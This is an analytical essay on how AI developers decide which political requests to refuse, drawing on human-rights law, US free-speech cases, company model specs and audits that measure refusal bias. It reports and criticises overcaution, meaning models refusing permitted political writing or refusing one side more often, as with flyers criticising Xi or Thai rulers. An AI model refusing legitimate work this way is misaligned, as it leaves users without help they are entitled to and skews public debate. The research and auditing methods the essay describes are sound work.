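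Article 19 permits restrictions on speech for fewer aims than a cautious developer might like. In General Comment 34, the UN Human Rights Committee tells states to take extreme care with national-security laws. States may not use these laws to withhold information of legitimate public interest that does not harm security, and the laws should not generally cover information about scientific progress. In an earlier case against South Korea, the Committee decided that national security did not justify restricting a statement in support of a labour dispute. A filter that blocks nearly all biology would be very hard to defend on national-security grounds.

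The Committee also wants clear definitions for offences such as "glorifying" or "justifying" terrorism. A developer can treat instructions and opinions differently. Bomb-making instructions threaten public order whatever the user's politics. An essay arguing that an armed rebellion was justified expresses an opinion, and historians have written many such essays.

Public health is the least certain of the aims, because the Committee names it without explaining it. Someone who asks how two recreational drugs interact is mostly risking their own health, and it isn't obvious that one person's risky choice is a matter of *public* health. A developer could reasonably answer that overdoses are a public-health problem when many people make the same choice. The developer would still have to show that refusing helps. Refusing may do harm instead, since the person may take both drugs anyway without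 knowing that the combination could stop their breathing.

### An angry post about asylum seekers

Suppose a user asks a model for a furious Facebook post saying that immigration is ruining their town and that the council must stop housing asylum seekers in the Station Hotel. Article 20 covers national, racial and religious hatred. Asylum seekers as such are not a national, racial or religious group, but a post about them can easily attack such a group. UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, has adapted the Rabat questions to speech about refugees and migrants.

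The table compares what a court would examine under each factor with what the model can see.

| Factor | What a court would examine | What the model can see |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Social and political tensions at the time | Little, unless it searches the local news |
| Speaker | The author's standing with the audience | Nothing reliable |
| Intent | Whether the author meant to turn readers against the group | Only what the request reveals |
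| Content and form | How direct and provocative the words are | All of it |
| Extent | Who could read the post, how it spread and how often | Only that the user mentioned Facebook |
| Likelihood of harm | Whether readers would probably act on it | Not much more than a guess |

The missing facts could change the answer. If the author is a retired bus driver with forty followers and it is an ordinary week, the post is local politics. If a crowd is already gathering outside the hotel and the author has 200,000 followers, the same words might help start an attack. One of the Oversight Board's decisions on incitement concerned posts supporting riots in the United Kingdom, so the second case has some basis in experience.

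Asking the user who they are and who will read the post would mainly delay honest people, because the model can't check the answers and anyone planning an attack would lie.

The model does have the words of the post, and sometimes they are enough to decide. If the user wants the post to tell people when to meet at the hotel and to bring petrol, no fact about the speaker could make that acceptable. Complaints about the council, the cost or the housing queue don't need further inquiry either. A line saying that everyone in the hotel is a criminal is harder to judge. A court applying the Rabat factors probably wouldn't convict someone for that line alone. The model could write the rest of the post as angrily as the user likes, leave out that claim and tell the user it has done so.

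To judge intent and scale, UNHCR asks whether the speaker used automated software with fake profiles. This kind of coordination may be easier to detect in a request to a model than on Facebook. A request for 300 versions of the post, each in the voice of a different resident, shows that the campaign is organised, but on Facebook the results might look like posts from 300 angry residents.

### Private drafts and public posts

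When the model finishes writing, only the user has read the post, and they might tone it down, show it to a friend or delete it. Under a definition that OHCHR reproduces, "advocacy" in Article 20 requires an intention to promote hatred publicly. A draft written only to vent would therefore not count as advocacy, however nasty it is. A draft for Facebook is different because the user has already said that they plan to publish it.

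The think tank The Future of Free Speech argues for leaving stricter control to the platforms that distribute the text. Much of the reasoning behind Article 19 supports this. Whoever restricts expression has to identify the particular threat, and a developer that doesn't know the speaker, the audience or the local news can't do that. A platform such as Facebook can see the account, its followers and the replies. It can also slow the post's spread or add a label instead of removing it. If the author has broken the law, a court can find out more than either the developer or the platform.

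But not every text passes through a platform. The user may print the post as a leaflet or send it through an encrypted messaging app, where no moderator will read it. Platforms also tend to act only after publication, and an hour's delay may be too long if the crowd is already outside the hotel.

Leaving the decision to a platform can also mean leaving it to another model, or even the same one. The Oversight Board reports that social media companies increasingly use language models for moderation. A model that is overcautious about political criticism might refuse to draft a post and then, as a moderator, remove the version the user wrote without it. Meta, which builds models and owns Facebook, could at least write one set of rules for drafting and a stricter set for distribution, and check that its moderation model follows the stricter set.

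For political writing, not knowing who will publish a text or when is mostly a reason for the model to answer. Almost any angry text could do harm if the wrong person published it at the wrong moment, so a developer that refused whenever it could imagine such a case would refuse nearly all of them. It should still refuse when the words would be dangerous whoever published them, as in the petrol example, or when the request itself reveals an organised deception. It should also be stricter if the user lets the model post directly to their account, because the model is then helping to distribute the text and can check the account's follower count.

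None of this helps with text that does harm without being published. A threatening letter to one family in the hotel needs only one reader, and a procedure for growing a dangerous virus is most useful to someone who never shows it to anybody. Platforms won't get a chance to stop either, so the developer can't leave the decision to them.

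## Deciding what viewpoint neutrality requires of a model

Under the American ban on viewpoint discrimination, a court first compares how a government treats opposing opinions, and only then considers the harm a text might do. A model could refuse very little and still fail this test if nearly everything it refused came from one side of an argument.

### Excluding a subject or a side

The University of Virginia used student fees to pay the printers of student magazines. It would not pay for *Wide Awake*, which wrote about racism, stress and eating disorders from a Christian point of view, because the university's guidelines excluded publications that mainly promoted a belief about a deity. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for the magazine by five votes to four. Other magazines could write about racism at the university's expense, so the university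 had excluded a point of view rather than a subject. The dissenters objected that the guidelines treated Christians, Muslims and atheists alike. Justice Kennedy answered that many debates have more than two sides, and that shutting out several of them is as bad as shutting out one.

A model could make the same mistake without favouring any religion. If it wrote secular essays against euthanasia but refused to write religious ones, it would still be making that mistake even if it also refused to write attacks on religion.

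*R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992) concerned a teenager accused of burning a cross in a Black family's yard. St. Paul charged him under an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger or alarm on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's courts had limited the ordinance to "fighting words", insults likely to start a fight, which a government may normally ban. The Supreme Court still struck it down. Justice Scalia wrote that St. Paul could ban all fighting words, but that this ordinance let people who preached tolerance use them against bigots while forbidding the bigots to use them in reply. He explained that a government may single out threats against the president, because the danger of violence is the reason for banning threats at all, but may not single out threats that mention the president's policy on inner cities. By the same reasoning, a developer could be stricter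 about nerve agents than about other poisons, but not about insults from one political side.

Claude wrote flyers against Trump but not against Xi, and the closest precedent is *Boos v. Barry* (1988). A law in Washington, D.C. banned signs near an embassy if they would bring that embassy's government into disrepute. Justice O'Connor thought the law restricted a subject, criticism of foreign governments, rather than a viewpoint. Only two other justices joined that part of her opinion, and it is hard to reconcile with later cases, because the law still allowed signs praising the same government. The Court struck the law down anyway. A state rule that reproduced Claude's behaviour would very probably fail too, whether a court said it restricted a subject or a viewpoint.

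### Offence as a viewpoint

Simon Tam named his Asian American rock band The Slants to weaken the insult. The federal trademark office refused to register the name because the law barred marks that disparage people. The government argued that the law was neutral because it protected every group. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Tam. Justice Alito wrote that "giving offense is a viewpoint", and Justice Kennedy added that stopping all sides from criticising their opponents makes a law more viewpoint-based.

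Two years later, in *Iancu v. Brunetti*, the Court struck down a ban on "immoral or scandalous" trademarks in a case about a clothing brand called FUCT. Justice Kagan pointed out that the trademark office had registered anti-drug slogans but refused slogans that made light of drugs.

Neither law stopped anyone from using a name. Tam's band could still perform as The Slants, but without the legal advantages of registration. Because the trademark office only withheld its help, these cases are more like a model's refusal than most censorship cases are, although the office was part of the government.

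A seemingly even-handed rule that a model must never insult a politician would fail this test because it allows praise and blocks ridicule. A developer that wants a polite model can make politeness a default that users can switch off. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast them, a request that generally outranks the rule against abuse. The same approach would work for a satirical poem about a president.

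### Services with a limited purpose

Courts are more lenient when a government opens a place or a fund for a particular purpose. The government may then exclude whole subjects, as long as the limit is reasonable for that purpose and does not favour a viewpoint. A public library can reserve a room for book clubs, but it can't turn away only the clubs that read socialist authors.

A viewpoint-neutral limit on speech can still be unreasonable. Minnesota banned "political" clothing inside polling stations, and in 2018 the Supreme Court struck the ban down because the state had not defined the word clearly enough. The state's lawyer had told the justices that a shirt printed with the Second Amendment would break the rule but one with the First Amendment would not.

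A tax office's chatbot could therefore decline all political writing, if its rules defined "political" more clearly than Minnesota's law did. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude would struggle to rely on this more lenient standard, because they invite people to ask about nearly anything.

### The counsellor and the teenager

Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, treats clients only by talking with them. Some of her young clients are content with their sexual orientation and want help with family or friends. Others want to reduce unwanted attractions or feel more at ease with their bodies. Under Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, she could support the first group but risked fines, probation or the loss of her licence if she helped the second group change. An unlicensed life coach could lawfully have given the same advice.

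In *Chiles v. Salazar*, Colorado argued that it was regulating a treatment, and that Chiles could still criticise the law or suggest that clients see someone without a licence. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, replied that speech doesn't become conduct just because a state calls it a treatment. He noted that in 1952 the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Under Colorado's argument, a state could have banned counsellors from affirming gay clients at that time. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, but strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

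Justice Kagan agreed, in an opinion that Justice Sotomayor joined, and wrote that the reverse law, which banned affirming therapy but allowed attempts to change a client, would fail for the same reason. But she thought a law that restricted what counsellors say without taking a side would be a harder case, because there might be little risk that officials were suppressing ideas. She cited *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), in which the Court upheld a rule against registering a living person's name as a trademark without their consent. Elster had wanted to register "Trump too small". A model that refused to put anyone's name on a flyer without their consent would be neutral in the same formal sense, though few politicians would consent to a flyer that attacked them.

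Justice Jackson, the lone dissenter, argued that standards of medical care have to favour some views over others. A state can forbid a dietitian to tell an anorexic patient to eat less, and it can require doctors to discourage smoking without also letting them encourage it. Patients come to a professional for expertise, she wrote, and hearing every existing opinion doesn't help them. Chiles could still argue for conversion therapy in public, but Colorado would not let her practise it on children.

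Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot that he is gay and asks for help to stop being attracted to boys. The model responds with support and declines to help him change. If Colorado had ordered developers to build it that way, the order would probably fail under *Chiles*, even though it would not silence a human counsellor. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) argues that the ban on viewpoint discrimination covers government limits on AI because its readers and listeners have rights, whether or not the AI does.

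It doesn't follow that the developer should change the model. The developer is in Chiles's position, not Colorado's. The Court protected her choice of what to say to clients, and a counsellor who only affirms has the same freedom. Nobody suggested that Chiles had to offer both kinds of therapy.

The ruling also doesn't establish that conversion therapy works. Gorsuch accepted that people disagree fiercely about how best to help these children, and did not settle the question. Jackson cited the American Psychological Association's finding that no empirical evidence shows therapy in childhood can alter adult same-sex orientation. Former patients reported shame, depression and suicidal thoughts. A developer that relies on this evidence to justify a refusal is doing the same thing as when its model declines to plan a starvation diet for an anorexic teenager.

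Kagan's mirror image is a good check on the developer's motives. The developer is following the evidence if it would accept a model that offered to help the boy change and declined to affirm him, provided the research firmly supported that approach. If it would keep its rule whatever researchers found, it has taken a side and should admit it.

The developer's rule should also be narrower than Colorado's, which covered efforts to change "behaviors" and "gender expressions" as well as orientation. The model can help a religious teenager who accepts that he is gay but wants to remain celibate, because he isn't asking it to change his attractions. Someone unsure about their gender may want to think it through without the model pushing them towards either answer. The model should also help people argue about the subject, such as a student defending the *Chiles* ruling or a pastor writing to a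 newspaper against a ban. Jackson's distinction between treating a patient and taking part in a debate is useful here, even though the other justices did not accept it as a legal rule.

### Refusals, quality of help and the model's own voice

The teenager wants advice, but someone who asks for a flyer or a speech wants a draft. A developer that promises neutrality should therefore specify whether the promise covers which requests the model refuses, how well it helps each side, or what it says in its own voice. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

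Refusals are the easiest to compare, since the model either writes what was requested or doesn't. Unequal help is harder to notice. Suppose two people ask for a speech to their town council about rent control. The supporter gets four developed arguments and a good closing line, while the opponent gets two short paragraphs and a reminder that housing is a complex issue. The model refused neither request, but the opponent goes into the meeting worse prepared.

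A developer might reply that both speeches are its own expression because its model wrote them, so it can favour whom it likes. Alito answered a similar argument in *Tam*, where the government claimed that registered trademarks were its own speech. He wrote that the government would then be "babbling prodigiously and incoherently", because so many trademarks contradict each other. If a model writes for and against rent control in the same minute, the two pieces can't both be OpenAI's opinion.

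When a user asks which side is right, the developer has a much better claim to decide what the model says. American law lets even a government take sides when it speaks for itself, so a health department can campaign against smoking without also paying for advertisements in favour of it. The ban on viewpoint discrimination therefore gives no reason to stop a model from expressing opinions. A developer might still want the model to withhold them, because so many people use the same model and few of them have asked for its political views.

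A model that withholds its opinion can still favor one side, or appear to. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks what share of the budget should go to schools. If the model replies only that schools currently get 30%, some readers will think it approves of that figure. Fisher and colleagues also warn that refusing political requests from only one side can bias a system.

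### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* separates fixed rules from defaults that users or businesses building on the company's models can change. The two defaults that matter most here are to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Zvi lists both from the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The first covers the model's own voice and the second mainly covers refusals.

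In its 2026 account of these rules, OpenAI says that only an explicit instruction can override the default of objectivity. A campaign could tell the model to argue for its candidate, but the model should not shift towards a user's politics because of hints in the conversation. OpenAI also pledges never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This pledge is valuable because users normally can't see those messages, but it doesn't cover a model that became cautious about one ruler by accident during training.

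OpenAI concedes that different models might interpret the Spec differently, and gives as an example the sentence saying that a model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". The warning comes from a study comparing the Spec with people's preferences, in which OpenAI had a model rank answers according to the document. A news report from October 2025, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, makes the related complaint that OpenAI never defined bias in its research on political bias. OpenAI measured whether ChatGPT acted as if it had political opinions, amplified users' emotional language or covered a disputed topic one-sidedly.

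Anthropic's best-known promise is about the quality of Claude's help. Fortune (2025) reports that the company trains Claude for "political even-handedness", meaning that it should treat competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. The blogger Szczesny quotes a passage from the company's constitution for the model that calls for "professional reticence" about Claude's personal opinions.

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version) is Anthropic's final authority on how Claude should behave, but it is written mainly for Claude. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people and included sample requests with good and bad answers. In one sample, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and a reply that makes the user justify the idea ethically counts as a violation. An auditor can compare a real refusal with an example like this more easily than with a description of good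 character.

Loose wording could matter more in Anthropic's document, because Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data. If Claude misread a sentence about reticence as a reason to avoid political drafting, it could repeat the mistake in many training examples. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended, and Anthropic promises to describe the differences in its system cards.

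Anthropic's promise of equal depth may not cover the flyers against Trump and Xi, because opposing Trump and opposing Xi aren't competing views, and the same person may well hold both. OpenAI's sentence about the opinion spectrum covers the case more directly, because a flyer against Xi expresses an opinion however the model treats other leaders.

### Which requests count as the same

Calling a model biased for treating two requests differently assumes that the requests were alike in every way that matters. Critics of neutrality say that deciding which differences matter is a political judgment.

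Sometimes a model seems to favour one side only because the user worded two requests differently. In April 2023 ChatGPT wrote Sunstein a false advertisement claiming that aspirin prevents cancer, but refused to write one making the same claim for chocolate brownies. The wording may explain the difference, because Sunstein had asked for the aspirin advertisement "for fun" and left those words out of the other request.

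Other pairs of requests are lopsided however carefully someone words them. "Explain why voter ID laws are not racist" is the obvious counterpart to "Explain why voter ID laws are racist", but it puts the person making it on the defensive. A supporter of the laws would rather have the model explain why the laws prevent fraud.

The choice of sides also depends on the country. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* notes that the answers Anthropic rewards in training can include lines about respecting "traditional values and institutions", and concludes that the company is adapting Claude to current American political demands. That seems a little unfair, since a model that could never express respect for tradition would not be useful to conservative speechwriters in any country. Still, the midpoint between Democrats and Republicans is not the political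 midpoint in Norway or India. Fisher and colleagues argue that no midpoint is neutral, because moderate views are political positions too.

Viewpoint neutrality in refusals requires a developer to be able to explain each difference in treatment without mentioning the opinion, not to find a middle position. If the model writes a letter criticising a landlord but refuses one criticising a tenant, the developer can justify the refusal by showing that the second letter contained a threat, provided the model would also refuse a threat against the landlord. Saying that criticism of Xi Jinping is more sensitive than criticism of other leaders is not a good explanation, because it only restates that someone objects to the opinion. Developers can also ask people on each side to write the requests they would really make, rather than rely on one team's idea of the opposing argument.

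This method helps much less when the model writes in its own voice. If the model has to summarise a dispute over abortion in two hundred words, someone has to decide which arguments to include.

### Opinions and settled facts

A second objection is that neutrality can make nonsense respectable. Jennifer Bard (2026), a professor of law and medicine at the University of Cincinnati, warns that after *Chiles* people can present any standard of medical care as a matter of opinion. The worry has some basis. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chiles v. Salazar (2026)* notes that the ruling was praised by Children's Health Defense, which has two pending lawsuits over doctors' speech about COVID. The group is suing medical boards in California and Washington over policies aimed at doctors who promote misinformation.

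A model that gives equal space to a well-supported claim and a weak one can leave readers thinking the evidence is evenly divided, a problem Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". They add that the quality of available material may differ between political viewpoints, so a model might have to use worse sources to make its coverage look balanced.

The law doesn't require anyone to treat facts as opinions. *Chiles* leaves governments free to punish fraud and defamation under long-established rules. Sunstein argues that the same limits apply to text from an AI, so a false commercial advertisement has no more protection when ChatGPT writes it. But the Supreme Court has refused to extend these exceptions to every false statement, so a statement usually doesn't lose protection just because it is false.

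As with the post about a COVID-19 laboratory leak, the model can keep its own view of the facts separate from the user's draft. If someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, the model should say that they don't. If a parent wants help with a letter opposing a school's vaccine requirement, the model can write it using arguments about consent or religious freedom, and tell the parent, outside the letter, which medical claims are false. The model should not refuse to write the letter just because many people who oppose such requirements also believe false things about vaccines.

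The boundary between fact and opinion is sometimes unclear. It is a fact that burning fossil fuels warms the climate and an opinion that a carbon tax is the best response. The claim that a particular tax would cost jobs in a particular town falls between the two. A developer has to judge how strong the evidence is, and its staff's politics may influence that judgement. Gorsuch's example from 1952 is a reason to let users see and challenge the evidence, but not to pretend that every question is open.

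### Hatred as a viewpoint

A state that bans incitement to racial or religious hatred, as Article 20(2) of the Covenant requires, draws a line by viewpoint, which American law forbids. The United States ratified the Covenant in June 1992 with a reservation saying that Article 20 would not require it to restrict constitutionally protected speech. Two weeks later the Supreme Court decided *R.A.V.*

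A developer could avoid much of the conflict by refusing threats and calls for violence against anyone, whatever the motive. This is close to what Scalia told St. Paul to do. But it leaves a gap because Article 20 also covers incitement to discrimination. Suppose someone wants a leaflet that calls Roma families vermin and urges landlords not to rent to them. It contains no threat or call for violence. A model that refuses to write it but writes a leaflet urging landlords to welcome Roma tenants has discriminated by viewpoint.

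The model should still refuse the leaflet, and the developer should admit that this is an exception to neutrality. The ban on viewpoint discrimination exists mainly because a government that can outlaw one side of an argument will be tempted to outlaw its opponents. A developer has a weaker version of that power and can't prosecute the author, but it could still abuse the exception. It should therefore apply the same rule to hatred of Christians, Muslims, Jews and Roma, and use the Rabat factors to keep the exception narrow. The model should still help a user who wants to argue that immigration is too high. A developer can reasonably choose the American rule instead, but then it shouldn't claim to follow the whole Covenant.

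### How close a model can come

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible. Even tolerance is a value that some people reject, and staying out of a dispute tends to help whoever is already stronger. Training data and the people who rate answers have biases. Answers also vary by chance, so a model that was neutral on average could still give a particular user a biased answer. Not everyone wants neutrality, either, since people tend to prefer models that agree with them.

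They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. They rate each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control.

| Approximation | What it means | Rated poorly for |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model does not answer | Usefulness, control |
| Avoidance | It says something related without answering | Clarity, control |
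| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It labels the bias in an answer | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers alike whatever metadata comes with a request | Control |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their bias | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | Users get a description of the model's overall bias | Safety, fairness |
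| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings are available | Safety, clarity |

Refusal scores well on fairness, but it deserves that score only if the model refuses every side. Even then the user gets no help, so refusal suits a request for the model's personal verdict on a president better than a request to draft a speech. For explaining a dispute, reasonable pluralism is usually better, though the answers can get long and someone has to decide which views are reasonable.

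Uniform neutrality has the best ratings, but it only covers how a model answers the same request under different metadata. Fisher and colleagues write it as *M*(*x*|*K*) ≈ *M*(*x*|*L*), where *M* is the model's answer, *x* is the request, and *K* and *L* are two sets of metadata, which might include the user's location. A model that gave the same flyer to users in Sydney and Beijing would satisfy the formula. So would a model that refused both users the flyer against Xi, because the name on the flyer is part of *x*. To catch that refusal, a developer has to compare *M*(*x*) with *M*(*x′*), where *x′* is the same request with only the name or the side changed. The two answers should differ in what they argue, but the model should either write both equally well or write neither.

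Under neutrality through diversity, no single developer has to make its model balanced, as long as both a progressive model and a conservative one are available. This approach fails when a user has access to only one model, or when several models are reluctant to write the same kind of content, as the Oversight Board found with criticism of repressive governments.

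## Measuring whether refusals favour one side

Asking a model for the same flyer with a different name on it can expose one odd refusal. But answers vary by chance, and any single pair of requests may differ in a way nobody noticed, so a developer or auditor who wants to know whether the model generally favours one side needs a few hundred pairs, a fixed definition of refusal and some simple arithmetic.

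### Writing the pairs

The two requests in a pair should differ only in the side taken or the person criticised. For example, one might ask for a letter supporting a higher minimum wage and the other for a letter opposing it. The tester should assign one request to side A and the other to side B before running any tests, because a tester who has seen the results may be tempted to choose the grouping that produces the most striking pattern.

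The pairs should cover several kinds of task. When Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 for the arguments behind 24 controversial views, it gave them every time, but it wrote only 58% of the 40 Facebook posts they requested. It would have received full marks on a test of questions alone. The set described in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is broader. It has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and includes requests for essays, stories and jokes.

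Testers who pick their own topics may find bias mainly because they knew where to look. Greene and Shapiro (2025), in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, avoided this by drawing 50 headlines at random from 30 news outlets popular in the United States. They had AI models turn the headlines into 264 questions, then asked four models to answer each question "yes" and "no", and to write a social media post for each answer. Some of the questions, however, have only one sensible answer. One was whether event organisers should always prioritise safety, and a model's refusal to argue against that is little evidence of political bias.

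Testers should send each request to the model several times, each time in a fresh conversation. The Oversight Board sent every prompt five times. When it asked for a flyer against Shigeru Ishiba, then Japan's prime minister, Claude wrote one in three of the five attempts, so a tester who asked only once could have recorded either result.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

None of the four models that Greene and Shapiro tested refused anything outright. But when they requested posts arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 wrote posts arguing "yes" 22% of the time. For example, when they asked for a post arguing that suspending a professor for online comments about Gaza would not infringe academic freedom, GPT-4o instead wrote a defence of academic freedom. A tester who counted only replies like "I can't help with that" would have missed these reversals.

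Some of these reversals may be due to confusion. The models were instructed to use the arguments for a "no" without answering or repeating the question, which is easy to get wrong. The cause makes little difference to the user, who asked for one post and got its opposite.

The tester should write down what counts as a refusal for each task. The Oversight Board, for example, counted neutral or flattering flyers, and poems with no criticism in them, as refusals. A requested post with a counterargument attached is harder to classify. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues counted such answers as compliance if the model had engaged with the request. A stricter tester could count them as refusals, provided the rule is the same for both sides.

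When there are thousands of answers, most testers use another model to label them, and people have to check its labels. The Oversight Board first had people label 1,090 answers, and used those to build a separate automatic labeller for each of its seven prompts. It then tested the labellers on 390 new answers. Two people judged each new answer without seeing the other's decision or the labeller's label. The labellers were right 97% of the time, and their ten mistakes were five missed refusals and five answers wrongly labelled as refusals. It also matters that mistakes are spread evenly between the two sides being compared. Random mistakes tend to hide a real difference between the sides, but a labeller that detects refusals more easily on one side can make a difference appear where there is none.

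Models used as graders can also disagree about evasive answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them did little more than call the issue complex, while Claude rated such pairs as not even-handed. The two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. Human graders aren't a perfect standard either, since they agreed with one another only 85% of the time in a similar exercise.

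### A worked example

Suppose an auditor runs 200 pairs and gets these invented results.

| | Side B answered | Side B refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Side A answered** | 140 | 30 |
| **Side A refused** | 10 | 20 |

The model refused side A in 30 of the 200 pairs (10 + 20), or 15%, and side B in 50 (30 + 20), or 25%. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which is designed for paired data. It ignores the 160 pairs in which the model treated both sides alike, because they give no information about which side it favours. That leaves 40 lopsided pairs. A model with no preference should split them roughly 20–20, but this one split them 10–30. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the total:

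(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10.0

This corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.002, so a model with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven about twice in a thousand tests. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 16.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive. Some topics make a model more likely to refuse whichever side the user takes, and comparing within pairs removes that variation. If the auditor had treated the two sets of 200 requests as unrelated, the same refusal rates would have given a statistic of 6.25 and a *p*-value of about 0.012.

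If the auditor sends every request five times, there are still 200 pairs. Counting each repeat as a new pair could raise the statistic from 10 to 50 without adding any new topics. The auditor should first reduce the five answers to each request to one result, such as whether the model refused more often than not.

A low *p*-value also doesn't prove that the model refused side B's requests because of their opinions. The auditor should read the 30 pairs in which the model refused only side B, because side B's requests may have contained more threats or more aggressive wording. The auditor should also check each topic separately, because opposite biases can cancel out in the totals. For example, a model might refuse conservative posts about immigration and just as many progressive posts about policing.

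### Scoring openness and neutrality separately

The model in the example answered 320 of the 400 requests, so its openness is 80%. The 10-point gap measures its neutrality separately. If it had refused all 400 requests, the gap would have been zero, and a developer could have advertised the model as perfectly balanced.

In January 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama ran a similar test, sending 28 prompts, once each, to six chatbots. They discarded the results for Cohere's chatbot as unreliable, which left 140 answers from the other five. AI21 Labs' chatbot produced the requested content for 93% of the prompts, ChatGPT for 71%, Google's Gemini and Inflection's Pi for 46% each, and Claude for 36%.

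Eighteen of the prompts asked for Facebook posts, in nine opposing pairs. Claude refused all eighteen, so it favoured neither side but helped nobody who wanted a post. AI21's chatbot was the most open and wrote sixteen, but it favoured one side on two topics. It refused to write a post against letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments and one in favour of banning abortion, but wrote the opposing post in both cases.

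Across the five chatbots there were 45 pairs of posts. The chatbots wrote both posts in 11 pairs, refused both in 21 and refused only one in 13. In all 13, the refused post took the position more common among American conservatives. That position sometimes had majority support. A 2023 Gallup poll that Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama cite found that 69% of Americans wanted transgender athletes to play only on teams matching their birth gender.

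The 13 pairs are not independent, because they cover only five topics and several chatbots refused the same posts. If they were independent, chance would be a very poor explanation for the result, but five topics are much more likely to lean the same way by luck. With so few topics and one attempt per prompt, the result was good evidence about those posts but weaker evidence about political writing in general.

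The headline figures from the larger 2025 test, which used 512 prompts in all, also measure openness.

| Model | Arguments (24) | Facebook posts (40) | All 64 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% |
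| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% |

Small differences in the last column mean little. The gap between Llama and Gemini is about three prompts, and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues again sent each prompt only once. GPT-5 and DeepSeek have the same total but refused a different mix of requests. DeepSeek refused some requests for arguments, all on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs. GPT-5 refused none of those but refused more requests for posts. An auditor worried about one government's influence should be more interested in DeepSeek's refusals, which the total doesn't distinguish from GPT-5's.

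### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

The Oversight Board asked whether models are more reluctant to criticise governments that punish criticism. It chose five jurisdictions that enforce laws against insulting or criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each, it picked four targets of criticism: a named leader, a high office, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general.

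Ten models from six companies received seven prompts about every target. Two prompts asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for a justification of violence or a violent limerick. Each prompt was repeated five times, for a total of 14,000 requests. Of these, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

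The models generally refused flyers more often than limericks. For the two together, the average refusal rate was 14% for the permissive jurisdictions and 34% for the restrictive ones, but the Board's figures for eight of the ten models show that rates differed widely between models.

| Model | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 |
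| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% | 43 |

GPT-5.2 was almost as neutral as Grok 4 Fast but much less open. Llama 4 Maverick was far less neutral than GPT-5.2, but it refused nothing about the permissive jurisdictions, so it would have been better for someone protesting against Donald Trump. Someone protesting against Xi Jinping would probably have preferred GPT-5.2. Ranking these models by a single score would require deciding which protester matters more.

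The Board also reports an odds ratio of 8.63. Odds are refusals divided by non-refusals, so this doesn't mean that models refused 8.63 times as often. The average refusal rates, 34% and 14%, give an odds ratio of about 3.2. The 8.63 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between jurisdictions and between targets, and for some AI models refusing far more than others. It estimates the effect for a typical AI model, whereas models like Grok 4 Fast, which never refuse, bring the simple averages closer together.

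Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It strongly protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan but only 7.5% of those about the other four permissive jurisdictions. This may be because some models treat anything connected with China's territorial claims as sensitive, whatever Taiwanese law allows.

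The Board's table and text on Taiwan disagree for five other models. For example, Gemini 3 Flash refused 25% of the requests about Taiwan in the table, but according to the text it never refused. The figures agree if the Gemini and DeepSeek rows are swapped and the two GPT rows are swapped, so the rows were probably mislabelled. If so, DeepSeek-V3 refused 25%.

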